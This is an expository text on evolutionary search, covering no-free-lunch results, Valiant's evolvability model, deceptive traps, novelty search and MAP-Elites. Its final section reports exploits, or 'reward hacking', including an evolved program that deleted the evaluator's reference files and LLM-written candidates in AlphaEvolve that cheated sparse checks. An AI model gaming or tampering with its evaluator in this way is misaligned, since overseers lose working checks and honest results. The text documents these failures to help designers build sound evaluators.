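Few sets are closed in this way. With three candidates and two possible scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are. With eight candidates, 511 of about 10^77 are. Igel and Toussaint recognise that the closed sets could still be the ones that matter in practice. They also give a better argument, based on what a designer often knows, for example that changing one component of a circuit never takes its score from the lowest possible value to the highest. A set of functions limited like this can't be closed, because some rearrangement of the scores would put the highest next to the lowest.

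Another reason is that somebody has to be able to compute the score. There are 2^(2^100) ways to give each 100-bit string a score of 0 or 1, and evaluators shorter than a million bits can compute fewer than 2^1,000,000 of them. Almost all the functions in Wolpert and Macready's average are tables of random numbers too large for any computer to store.

When the theorem's premises fail, one search can be better than another, but knowing that they fail doesn't tell us which one is better or by how much. Igel and Toussaint call this a "Free Appetizer". In the example, staying close to a good candidate helped on the six remaining functions, but it would hurt on the two that were removed. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) identifies a property of problems that, under certain circumstances, is enough for local search to beat blind search. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch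 Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) finds that, on very small problems, some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others when the premises don't hold.

Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, conclude that a search needs knowledge of the specific problem to do better than random. Designers can build that knowledge into the encoding and its operators, and Igel and Sendhoff recommend making this bias explicit. Wolpert and Macready also warn against generalising from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems, a warning that applies to most comparisons in the literature.

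### Valiant's model of evolvability

The no-free-lunch theorems are about averages over scores that nobody would use. Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked the more practical question of which functions evolution can find with a realistic population in a realistic time. He was interested in biology, but his model also describes a designer who evolves a black-box system.

An input in this model is a list of n values, each 1 or −1, drawn from a probability distribution D. The target function f gives the ideal output, 1 or −1, for every input. A candidate r is a stored description of a function, and its performance is its average agreement with the target:

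Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Performance is 1 if the candidate is always right, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong. One generation has three steps:

1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current candidate, called its neighbourhood.
2. The evaluator estimates the performance of each variant on a random sample of inputs.
3. If any variants beat the current candidate by at least a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the search picks at random among the candidates whose performance is within the tolerance of the current one, including the current one itself.

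A class of targets is evolvable over D if one encoding and one set of mutations work for every target in the class. From any starting candidate, the search must reach a performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε. The number of variants, the sample size and the number of generations may grow at most polynomially in n and 1/ε. Mutation can involve any efficient computation, but its only information about the target is the candidates' overall performance.

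Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable over the uniform distribution, where all inputs are equally likely. A monotone conjunction is an AND of some of the variables, and the mutations add a variable, remove one or swap one for another. If the target is "x₁ and x₂ and x₃", a search might go like this:

| Candidate | Share of inputs right | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1/8 | −0.75 |
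| x₄ | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₄ | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₄ | 7/8 | 0.75 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ | 15/16 | 0.875 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 |

Every step raises performance, even the first, which adds a variable that isn't in the target. The target is true on only one input in eight, so any change that makes the candidate true less often helps at first. Once all the right variables are in place, removing the wrong one helps too.

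The search takes at most on the order of n log(n/ε) generations. Valiant's proof uses on the order of (n/ε)^6 sample inputs per candidate, or about 10^12 for ten variables and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. A polynomial limit therefore does not guarantee a fast search, though far fewer inputs may be enough in practice.

In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) ran the model with up to 50 variables and 1,000 inputs per test. Monotone conjunctions reached the required performance of 0.95 in about one generation. This is probably less impressive than it sounds, because a conjunction of 25 variables is true on one input in 34 million, so a candidate that is almost always false would pass the test without containing any of the right variables.

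The same effect may explain an odd result Fidalgo and Ye got when they allowed negated variables, as in "x₁ and not x₂". The success rate for conjunctions fell to 80 percent at n = 10 and recovered for larger n. They attribute the drop to large areas of equal scores. But a candidate that is always false has a performance of 0.94, just below the threshold, if the target has five variables, and 0.998 if it has ten. Valiant had already noted that with negated variables a candidate can do well by being false everywhere and then be hard to improve.

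### Parity with 20 inputs

A parity function outputs 1 if the number of 1s in some subset of the inputs is odd, and 0 otherwise. XOR is the parity of two inputs. With 20 inputs there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible subsets. Suppose the search target is the parity of one unknown subset.

Any wrong parity agrees with the target on exactly half of all inputs. Some variable belongs to one of the two subsets but not the other, and changing it changes only one function's output, which turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. The inputs therefore fall into pairs that differ only in that variable, with one agreement in each pair. A candidate that is wrong about a single variable has a performance of 0, the same as one wrong about all 20.

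With 20 inputs, 1,048,575 candidates get the same score, and only the target gets a different one. A search that never repeats a candidate needs about 524,000 tests on average to find the target, which a computer can do quickly. With 100 inputs, the average rises to about 6.3 × 10^29 tests.

Candidates that are not parities don't help much either. For any function with outputs of 1 and −1, the squares of its performances against all 2^n parities add up to 1, so a candidate can have a performance of 0.001 or more against at most a million of them. With a million test inputs, chance alone changes a measured performance by about 0.001, so smaller values are hard to detect. With 100 variables, one candidate can give a noticeable result for only about a million of the 10^30 possible targets, so the search needs about 10^24 candidates. Using an earlier theorem by Michael Kearns, Valiant concluded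 that parity functions are not evolvable over the uniform distribution, whatever the encoding and mutations.

The problem is easy for a program that can see labelled examples, meaning individual inputs with the correct outputs. Write all values as 0 or 1, and let s_i be 1 if variable i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. An input x with output y then gives the equation

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_n x_n = y (counting modulo 2)

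If the outputs for 110, 011 and 111 are 1, 1 and 0, the equations for the three variables, modulo 2, are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. The first and third give s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the target is the XOR of x₁ and x₃. For 20 variables, 30 random examples are enough to identify the target more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The evaluator already has these labels, because it uses them to compute a score. Adding up the outcomes discards the record of which answers were wrong, and solving the equations requires that record. Lexicase selection keeps the outcomes separate, so Valiant's result doesn't cover it. But lexicase selection uses them only to choose parents, not to solve the equations.

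Parity is hard only when the subset may be large. If the designer knows that the target uses three of 20 variables, the search can try all 1,140 possible subsets.

### Known and unknown input distributions

Vitaly Feldman found a general rule behind these examples in 2008, as *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) recounts. He proved that a class is evolvable in Valiant's model exactly when a program can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the program chooses a function φ and receives the average of φ(x)f(x), accurate to within some tolerance. A candidate's performance is an average of this kind, so a program using these queries can learn whatever can be evolved. Feldman showed the converse by turning any efficient learning program of this type into an evolutionary algorithm.

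Ordinary statistical queries are more general. They can ask for the average of any function ψ(x, f(x)), such as the share of inputs that begin with a 1 and have a target output of 1. Because f(x) is always 1 or −1, the query splits into two parts:

ψ(x, f(x)) = a(x) + b(x)f(x)

where a(x) = [ψ(x, 1) + ψ(x, −1)]/2 and b(x) = [ψ(x, 1) − ψ(x, −1)]/2. The average of b(x)f(x) is a correlational query. The average of a(x) doesn't involve the target, so a designer who knows the input distribution can calculate it. With a known distribution, evolution can therefore find everything that a program can learn efficiently from statistical queries. This is a large class. According to Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, most known learning algorithms can be converted to use such queries.

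If the distribution is unknown, so is the average of a(x), and much less can evolve. Kanade reports that functions true on only one input can evolve under every distribution, but conjunctions can't. A linear separator adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, as a single artificial neuron can. Evolution can't even be guaranteed to match one noticeably better than guessing would. Engineers know the distribution if they generate their own test inputs, but usually don't if the data comes from customers or sensors.

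These limits also depend on how the designer measures error. Feldman's 2010 paper lets candidates output any number between −1 and 1 and scores them by their average squared error, which is

E[(r − f)²] = E[r²] − 2E[rf] + 1

Testing r and −r and adding their errors cancels the middle term. The sum gives E[r²], which depends on the input distribution but not on the target. The squared error thus provides some information that correlations leave out. Feldman proved that, with this score, conjunctions can evolve under every distribution.

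He also proved that, for any fixed distribution, every class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries can evolve without performance ever falling. His method builds a small neighbourhood for each candidate that contains a better one unless the current candidate is already close to the target. Building this neighbourhood requires knowing how to learn the class from statistical queries, so the designer still has to match the search to the problem. Parity still can't evolve because no algorithm can learn it efficiently from statistical queries.

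### Real-valued functions and recombination

Many systems produce numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. In *Evolvability of Real Functions*, Paul Valiant (2014) proved that linear functions, and polynomials up to any fixed degree, can evolve under every input distribution. A single algorithm works for every convex measure of error, including absolute and squared error. This is consistent with the result on linear separators, because a linear function's output has no threshold and small changes in its weights cause small changes in its error. The result doesn't cover parity, because when variables take the values 1 and −1, the parity of k variables is their product, up to a sign, so its degree is k and has no fixed limit.

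The general algorithm imitates a complicated optimisation method, and Paul Valiant concedes that it is not a convincing account of biological evolution. He also analysed a simpler algorithm, in which a parent has many children, each changed in a random direction, and the best survive. He proved that it works for squared error. In simulations it also did well with absolute error, but in that case it seemed to need some descendants that were worse than their parents.

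Leslie Valiant's model has only one parent per generation. Paul Valiant reports that Varun Kanade extended it to populations with recombination, and found that some functions then need only a polylogarithmic number of generations (a power of log n) instead of a polynomial number. Recombination doesn't make new classes evolvable, though, so it can't solve the parity problem. A single parent can already store the genotypes of a whole population, and mutation can combine them.

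Kanade's paper on bottlenecks describes a different limit. Even when the scores contain enough information to identify the target, mutation may not be able to use it in a reasonable time. Kanade constructed functions whose outputs on certain inputs encode a set of labelled examples. A search can recover these examples from a modest number of scores and, with unlimited computing power, find a function that fits them. Finding such a function efficiently would solve a learning problem that is infeasible under standard assumptions in cryptography.

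### Staged targets and prior knowledge

These results concern a single target that doesn't change during the search. Leslie Valiant suggests that biological evolution works through "evolvable target pursuit", a series of stages, each with an evolvable target. The functions evolved in one stage serve as inputs to the next, and circuits of any complexity can evolve as long as each layer is useful on its own. He also proposes that this explains modularity, since a system that evolves in simple stages will consist of many small parts.

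Parity becomes easy to evolve if the score rewards it in stages. Suppose the target is the parity of ten of the 20 variables, and the score first rewards the parity of one of those ten, then of two, and so on. Each stage adds one variable, so the search needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 11 = 155 tests. But whoever sets these rewards has to know the ten variables already. Valiant attributes suitable stages in nature to lucky combinations of the environment and what has already evolved. An engineer has to supply the stages, as with the rewards for simpler functions in Avida.

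The model also requires the search to succeed from any starting candidate. More can evolve if the designer can choose the start. For example, Valiant showed that conjunctions with negated variables can evolve over the uniform distribution if the search starts from the conjunction that is always true.

The parity result still holds when a language model writes the candidates, provided the subset is random and the model learns about it only from scores, because the proof allows any method of choosing candidates. But few engineers want a function picked at random from a million equally likely ones, and they can usually describe what they want. If an engineer tells the model that the target is a parity and gives it 30 labelled examples, the model can write a program that solves the equations those examples define, and one evaluation can confirm the answer.

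The designer can also change what evolves. Suppose the evaluator gives each candidate program labelled examples of a new random parity and scores its predictions on other inputs. The goal is then to find a learning method that works for every parity, rather than the subset of input bits that defines one. A program can learn a parity by solving linear equations, and textbooks describe how to do this, so a language model may write such a program on its first attempt. Random mutation of source code would have to assemble it from parts, and most incomplete versions would predict no better than chance.

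## Scores that lead the search away from the goal

On the parity problem, every wrong parity gets the same score, so selection has no basis for choosing among them. A score is deceptive if the candidate the designer wants scores highest, but improvements in the score lead the search away from it.

David Goldberg gave the original definition of a deceptive problem in 1987. As Lehman and Stanley summarise it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), a problem is deceptive if combining its small building blocks doesn't lead to the best candidate.

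### A five-bit trap

Suppose the string 11111 scores 5, and every other five-bit string scores 4 minus its number of ones. The second-best string is then 00000, with a score of 4. In a random population, strings that start with 0 have an average score of 2, and strings that start with 1 average 1.375, although the best string starts with 1. Fixing more bits doesn't help until all five are in place:

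| Number of bits fixed | Average score if they are all 0 | Average score if they are all 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

A simple hill-climber flips one random bit at a time and keeps the result if the score is no lower. From a random start, it reaches 11111 in one run out of 16. To do so, it has to start there, or start with four ones and flip the remaining zero first. Otherwise it goes to 00000 and stays there.

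This problem is easy to solve by trying all 32 strings, so researchers usually put several traps side by side and add up their scores. Ten traps make a 50-bit string with a best score of 50. The other 1,023 combinations of 00000 and 11111 blocks are all local optima, and the hill-climber now finds the best string in about one run in a trillion. The (1+1) EA can correct a block by flipping five zeros at once, as on a Jump function, but the average wait for any given block is about 780 million evaluations.

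Ordinary crossover does little better because it breaks up blocks. *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm* notes that most crossover operators need exponential time on such problems.

### Learning which bits belong together

The remedy is to exchange whole blocks. If one string has 00000 where another has 11111, copying the whole 11111 block into the first string raises its score by 1. Selection then favours the 11111 block, even though it disfavours most of the block's parts.

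The Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA) takes a list of groups of bits. For each group, it copies those bits from a randomly chosen donor into the current string and keeps the change only if the score rises. A string can never lose a correct block if each group is exactly one trap, but it can if the groups are wrong. For example, 11111 00011 scores 7 and 00000 00000 scores 8, so an algorithm that treats these ten bits as a single group would replace the first string with the second and lose the correct block 11111.

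*Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (Qiao, 2024) derives an upper bound on the evaluations GOMEA needs when it is given the right groups of bits. For m traps of k bits, the bound is on the order of m³2^k, with high probability. For ten five-bit traps that is 32,000 evaluations, ignoring constant factors. The search can be this fast because a large enough random population already contains all the correct blocks. With 320 random strings, the chance that 11111 appears at least once in each of the ten positions is over 99.9 percent. The derivation approximates the spread of correct blocks by a smooth curve and assumes many more traps than bits per trap.

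In an experiment with six four-bit traps, Qiao also tested a genetic algorithm with ordinary crossover and a rule for preserving variety. The algorithm found the best string only about half the time, even with ten times GOMEA's evaluation limit and a population that very probably contained every correct block.

Qiao's analysis gives the algorithm the groups in advance. On a real problem, the algorithm has to work them out from the population, which researchers call linkage learning. It can do this because selection makes bits in the same group correlated. Of the 32 possible blocks, seven score 3 or more: 00000, the five blocks with a single one, and 11111. Any given bit is 1 in two of these seven, so if bits were independent, two given bits would both be 1 about one time in 12, but they are both 1 one time in seven. Statistics on pairs can therefore reveal which bits belong together, even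 while selection favours the wrong value for each bit. *Optimization by Pairwise Linkage Detection, Incremental Linkage Set, and Restricted/Back Mixing* (2018) describes one algorithm that looks for such pairs.

Linkage learning depends on the deceptive parts being small. A 30-bit trap has about a billion possible settings, so a random population of any practical size is unlikely to contain the right one, and knowing which bits belong together would not help.

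### Is deception what makes problems hard?

Researchers have disagreed about how much deception matters, but a problem can be hard without it. On Needle, where one string scores 1 and all others 0, every partial pattern of the best string has a slightly higher average than its rivals, so there is no deception, but the differences are too small for any search to detect. The Royal Road function R1 was not deceptive either, and the genetic algorithm still took ten times as many evaluations as a hill-climber. *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search* (Whitley, 1990) concluded that the only challenging problems are those with some deception, which is too strong if taken literally.

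John Grefenstette disagreed in a 1992 paper, *Deception Considered Harmful*. He argued in part that the definition relies on averages for a random population, like those in the table above, but selection changes the population after one generation. In a population that contains only 00000 and 11111, strings that start with 1 average 5 and strings that start with 0 average 4, so selection favours the right bit.

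Deception also doesn't always make a problem hard for evolution. In *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, Louis and Rawlins define a class of partially deceptive problems that are easy for genetic algorithms with crossover but hard for hill-climbers. Traps are also artificial functions. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* explains that researchers use them because an algorithm that can handle a function designed to defeat it should handle others that are no harder. Traps are therefore useful for testing algorithms, but they are poor evidence of how common deception is in engineering.

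Lehman and Stanley define deception without using averages. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. This definition makes every hard problem deceptive, including parity, so it settles the dispute by changing the meaning of "deceptive". Their experiments are more convincing than their definition because they use a task where the score clearly leads the search away from the goal.

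### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley used NEAT to evolve neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that detect the rough direction of the goal. The network's outputs turn the robot and drive it forwards or backwards. A run succeeds if a robot ends its trip within five units of the goal.

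The ordinary version of the search scored each robot as a constant minus the straight-line distance from its final position to the goal. This score correctly ranks a robot that stops at the goal above all others, but the mazes have dead ends that come close to the goal. In the hard maze, the search has to go through robots that finish much further away before it finds one that reaches the goal.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the goal and favours robots that end up somewhere new. The novelty of a robot x is

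ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over i = 1 to k

where μ₁ to μ_k are the k robots with the most similar behaviour, from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time. A robot's behaviour here is its final position, and dist is the squared distance between two positions. Suppose k = 2 and earlier robots stopped at (10, 10), (12, 10) and (11, 11). A new robot that stops at (11, 10) has a novelty of 1, and one that stops at (20, 10) has a novelty of 73, wherever the goal is. The program checks for the goal only to know when to stop.

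As a control, the researchers also ran NEAT with random scores. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run:

| Method | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Distance to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Random selection | 21 | | 4 |

In the hard maze, distance to the goal guided the search no better than random numbers. Novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average in its successful runs. Once the archive contains many robots that stop in the same dead end, stopping there again earns a low novelty score, and robots that go elsewhere become parents. Ordinary NEAT already protects unusual networks through speciation, but that was not enough, because networks with different structures can all drive into the same dead end.

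Novelty search had a smaller advantage on a walking task. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot and defined each controller's behaviour as the robot's position, recorded every second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for a search that scored distance. Scoring distance favours robots that fall forwards as far as possible, and many of the runs that used this score never got beyond falling.

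### Large behaviour spaces

Novelty search can struggle when there are far too many new things to do. Removing two walls from the hard maze let robots drive out into endless empty space, where each new stopping place counted as novel and required no skill at avoiding walls. Novelty search solved this open maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search that scored distance solved it in 2.

Lehman and Stanley reply that a larger space of behaviours isn't necessarily harder to search. In the enclosed maze, they recorded each robot's position 200 times, so a behaviour consisted of 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently and wasn't significantly slower. They think this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which produce simple behaviours, so the search doesn't get stuck trying endless chaotic paths.

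Both results can be right. The walls limit where a robot can go, no matter how finely its path is recorded, while in the open maze it can keep doing new things without getting closer to the goal. The method therefore seems to need a task where doing something new usually requires a new skill.

Physics often limits what a robot can do, but many other black-box systems have no such limits. A circuit with two inputs and one output has 16 possible truth tables, and novelty search could try to find them all. With 20 inputs, there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, nearly all of them useless. Lehman and Stanley name pattern classification as a task that may not suit novelty search.

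### Knowledge in the behaviour measure

A second objection is that the designer implicitly builds the goal into the search by choosing what counts as behaviour. The goal of the maze is a position, and novelty search compares robots by their final positions. If it had compared them by their average speed, it would not have rewarded them for reaching new parts of the maze.

Lehman and Stanley point out that both methods used the same information, since the ordinary score also depended only on the final position. When they divided the maze into a 4 by 4 grid and treated all positions in a square as the same, novelty search took about three times as long but still did far better than the search for the goal. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots equally far from the goal then counted as the same even if they were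 in quite different parts of the maze, so the search could discard the one on the right path.

The objection is partly right, because the designer has to know which aspects of behaviour matter, and a bad choice can ruin the search. But the designer would need to know more to repair the original score. Measuring distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line would remove the deception, but the designer would already have to know the route.

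Novelty search also does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its results with an ordinary search, or using novelty and the original score as two objectives. They describe a replication of the maze experiment in which novelty alone found solutions fastest and the combination found more exact ones.

### Picbreeder images as targets

On the website Picbreeder, people evolve pictures without a common goal. The site shows a user 15 images, each drawn by a CPPN, and the user picks the ones to breed from. Users can publish an image for others to evolve further. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years, over 1,000 users had evolved almost 10,000 images, including recognisable faces, cars and insects.

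Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six of these images and tried to evolve them again with the same software. A score replaced the user. It compared each candidate with the target pixel by pixel, both in brightness and in how brightness changed between neighbouring pixels. Each image had 20 runs, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations:

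| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations when matched | Connections, original | Connections, re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | | 12 | |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | | 75 | |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | | 57 | |

The Skull's ancestors on Picbreeder looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept these images because they liked them, but a program that scored images by their similarity to a skull would have discarded them. This kind of score also changed the structure of the networks that succeeded. It favoured small local corrections that each added a few connections, and the re-evolved crescents needed nearly four times as many connections as the original.

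The method of comparing images may have been poor. Woolley and Stanley tested it by giving the search the right network structure for the simplest image and letting it evolve only the five weights, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. This shows that the score can guide a search to an easy target, but it is weak evidence that it could do the same for the skull. They argue more convincingly that a more accurate comparison would hinder the search further, because it would penalise the doughnut and the dish even more heavily.

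The experiment doesn't show that a search without a goal would find the Skull. Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull from a large collection after people had found it, and finding something striking among thousands of lines of descent is much easier than finding one particular image chosen in advance. This difference matters when comparing the Skull's line on Picbreeder, which took about 1,100 images (74 generations of 15), with the 20 failed runs, which tested 90 million. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that Picbreeder produced the Skull only once, that re-evolving it by hand is virtually impossible, and that users who arrive with a particular image in mind often find the site frustrating. They conclude that researchers should judge an evolutionary system by the range of good things it produces. That standard is reasonable for art, but not for an engineer who needs a specific device, such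 as a low-pass filter.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search keeps a score but applies it separately to each kind of behaviour. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The designer chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells, for example one cell for robots that are short and heavy. The algorithm then does the following:

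1. It creates some random candidates, measures the score and features of each, and keeps the best one in each cell.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate in it.
3. It measures the copy's score and features, which determine the cell where the copy belongs.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant has a lower score, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.
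5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, and returns the whole grid.

A 20-bit trap shows how this avoids deception. Let the feature be the number of ones, which gives 21 cells, and start from the string of all zeros, the local optimum. Flipping one bit gives a worse string, but the search keeps it because its cell is empty. The search can then reach two ones, then three, and so on. With one-bit mutations, it finds the string of all ones after about 1,100 evaluations on average. The (1+1) EA would have to flip all 20 bits at once, which takes about 10^26 evaluations.

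The result here depends mostly on the choice of feature. If the feature were the value of the first bit, there would be only two cells, and they would soon hold the string of all zeros and the string with a single one at the front. The search would discard every one-bit change to either string, so it would never finish. The objection to novelty search also applies to MAP-Elites.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on the eight-pixel image task that Clune had used to study modularity. The features were a network's connection cost and modularity, and the grid had 512 by 512 cells. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid and filled it with better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or an earlier method that combined novelty with local competition. It also found better single networks than the ordinary algorithm, even though that algorithm searched only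 for the best network. The researchers call these data preliminary.

They also traced where the best networks came from. Most had parents with fairly similar features, but their lines of descent often passed through many regions of the grid. A network that was good for one cell became the ancestor of a good network in a distant cell, much as the dish on Picbreeder led to the Skull.

But filling a grid takes many evaluations, and the number of cells multiplies with each extra feature. Dividing each of six features into ten ranges makes a million cells. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, notes that some versions use irregular cells instead of a regular grid, and tries to reduce the number of evaluations by exploiting what good candidates have in common.

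### Robots that recover from damage

A grid of different solutions is useful when the best one stops working. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) prepared a six-legged robot for damage by using MAP-Elites to build a map of many different ways to walk, with a predicted performance for each.

When the damaged robot can no longer walk properly, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the result and updates the predictions in the map. It repeats this until a tested gait is faster than 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted in the map. Suppose the highest prediction is 0.30 metres per second and the robot manages only 0.10. The predictions for that gait and similar ones fall, and a different gait now has the highest prediction, 0.25. If the robot walks at 0.23 with that gait, it stops searching, because 90 percent of 0.25 is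 0.225.

The robot found a working gait in less than two minutes, even with two of its six legs broken. A robotic arm with several broken motors also learned to place an object correctly in fewer than ten trials, usually in less than 30 seconds.

This speed depended on the map. When Cully and colleagues applied the same kind of trial-and-error method directly to the controller's settings, without the map, they found no working controllers. Most settings don't make a robot walk at all, whereas the map contains only gaits that worked before the damage.

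This requires some of those gaits to still work afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), which proposes a competing method, criticises the heavy computation needed to update the predictions and says the approach can't handle unknown, changing terrain.

### Archives and language models

Recent systems apply the same ideas to programs. AlphaEvolve (2025), for example, uses a form of quality-diversity search in its archive. The comparisons of evolution with repeated sampling tested whole systems, so they don't show how much the variety in such an archive contributes.

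A language model may also make some deceptive scores less of a problem. It can rewrite a whole function at once, which is like flipping all the bits of a trap together, and it can recognise a dead end from the task description. It helps less where it lacks relevant knowledge.

Researchers have also replaced Picbreeder's users with Gemini 2.5, a model that can interpret images. In each session, the model chooses which images to breed over 20 generations and publishes one to a shared archive, from which later sessions can start. The search is open-ended because it has no final target and can keep producing new things indefinitely. The researchers measure its success by the range of subjects in the archive. A model can make these choices far faster than people, but the images it chooses depend on its training, just as Picbreeder's images depended on its users' taste.

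### Searching without a fixed goal

In the maze, novelty search still produces a structure that meets a stated goal, even though the goal plays no part in selection. The designer provides a test that recognises success and separately specifies which differences in behaviour matter. The search then spreads through different behaviours until one passes the test. This works when the behaviours it can reach are few enough to cover, so novelty search extends evolution to some goals with misleading scores, but not to goals in general.

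Picbreeder produces structures that people find worth keeping, but nobody can request a particular one. An engineer can use such a search to discover possibilities, then decide which ones they want.

MAP-Elites lies between the two, because it needs a score but lets the designer postpone part of the specification. Cully's robot was not told in advance which legs would break. When damage changed the goal after the evolutionary search had finished, the robot met the new goal by testing a handful of gaits already in the map.

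## Candidates that satisfy the score and miss the goal

An exploit is a candidate that gets a high score through a flaw in the evaluator without doing what the designer wanted. Papers on language models often call this "reward hacking". A deceptive score causes a different failure, in which the search doesn't find the candidate the designer wants even though that candidate has the highest score.

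To tell the two problems apart, a designer can ask whether the candidate with the highest possible score would be acceptable. In the five-bit trap it would be, since 11111 is both the goal and the top scorer, and a method that handles deception can reach it. If the top scorer would be unacceptable, a better search method makes things worse by finding the exploit sooner, so the designer has to change the evaluator.

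### Flaws in the measure, the simulator and the checks

A candidate can score well without meeting the goal because the measure rewards the wrong thing, a simulator computes the wrong outputs, or a check accepts a candidate that breaks the rules. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects firsthand examples of each from researchers.

Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Sometimes it produced a tall, motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started out lowest. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as much, but they didn't jump. They had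 a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the pressure on the drums. A program scored well if it stopped the aircraft without putting much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The scores were due to a fault in the simulator. The programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer passing its highest number, and the simulator treated zero force as a perfectly gentle landing.

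GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and it scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

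Candidates that are programs can also interfere with the evaluator. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the evaluator compared a program's output with correct output stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that program and the others in the population.

These stories show that exploits occur with many kinds of evaluator, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the intended and the measured goal is probably the most common surprise in the field. This is an informed opinion, but the anecdotes came from people who had a surprise to report.

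### Exploits in program evolution

The same kinds of flaw have turned up in recent systems where a language model writes the candidates. Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve, though they don't say how often. One cause was an evaluator that tested only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) would pass because it is zero at all of those points, even though it is negative between them.

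In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) evolved programs that reconstruct the early distribution of matter in the universe from the present one. Cosmologists need such reconstructions to study baryon acoustic oscillations, a faint pattern that sound waves in the early universe left in the distribution of matter. The researchers first scored each program by the correlation between its reconstruction and the true initial state, averaged equally over all scales. The search found programs that gave up a lot of accuracy on large scales, where the signal is, for slight gains on small ones.

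Averaging all scales equally means that trade can raise the score when the small scales outnumber the large ones. Suppose there are ten ranges of scale, and a program's correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.70 in the two largest but rises by 0.07 in each of the other eight. The average goes up by 0.006. The researchers called the resulting algorithms scientifically useless. Unlike an empty list, though, these programs might have been useful to someone who cared about small scales. The measure didn't give large scales the priority that a cosmologist would have taken for granted.

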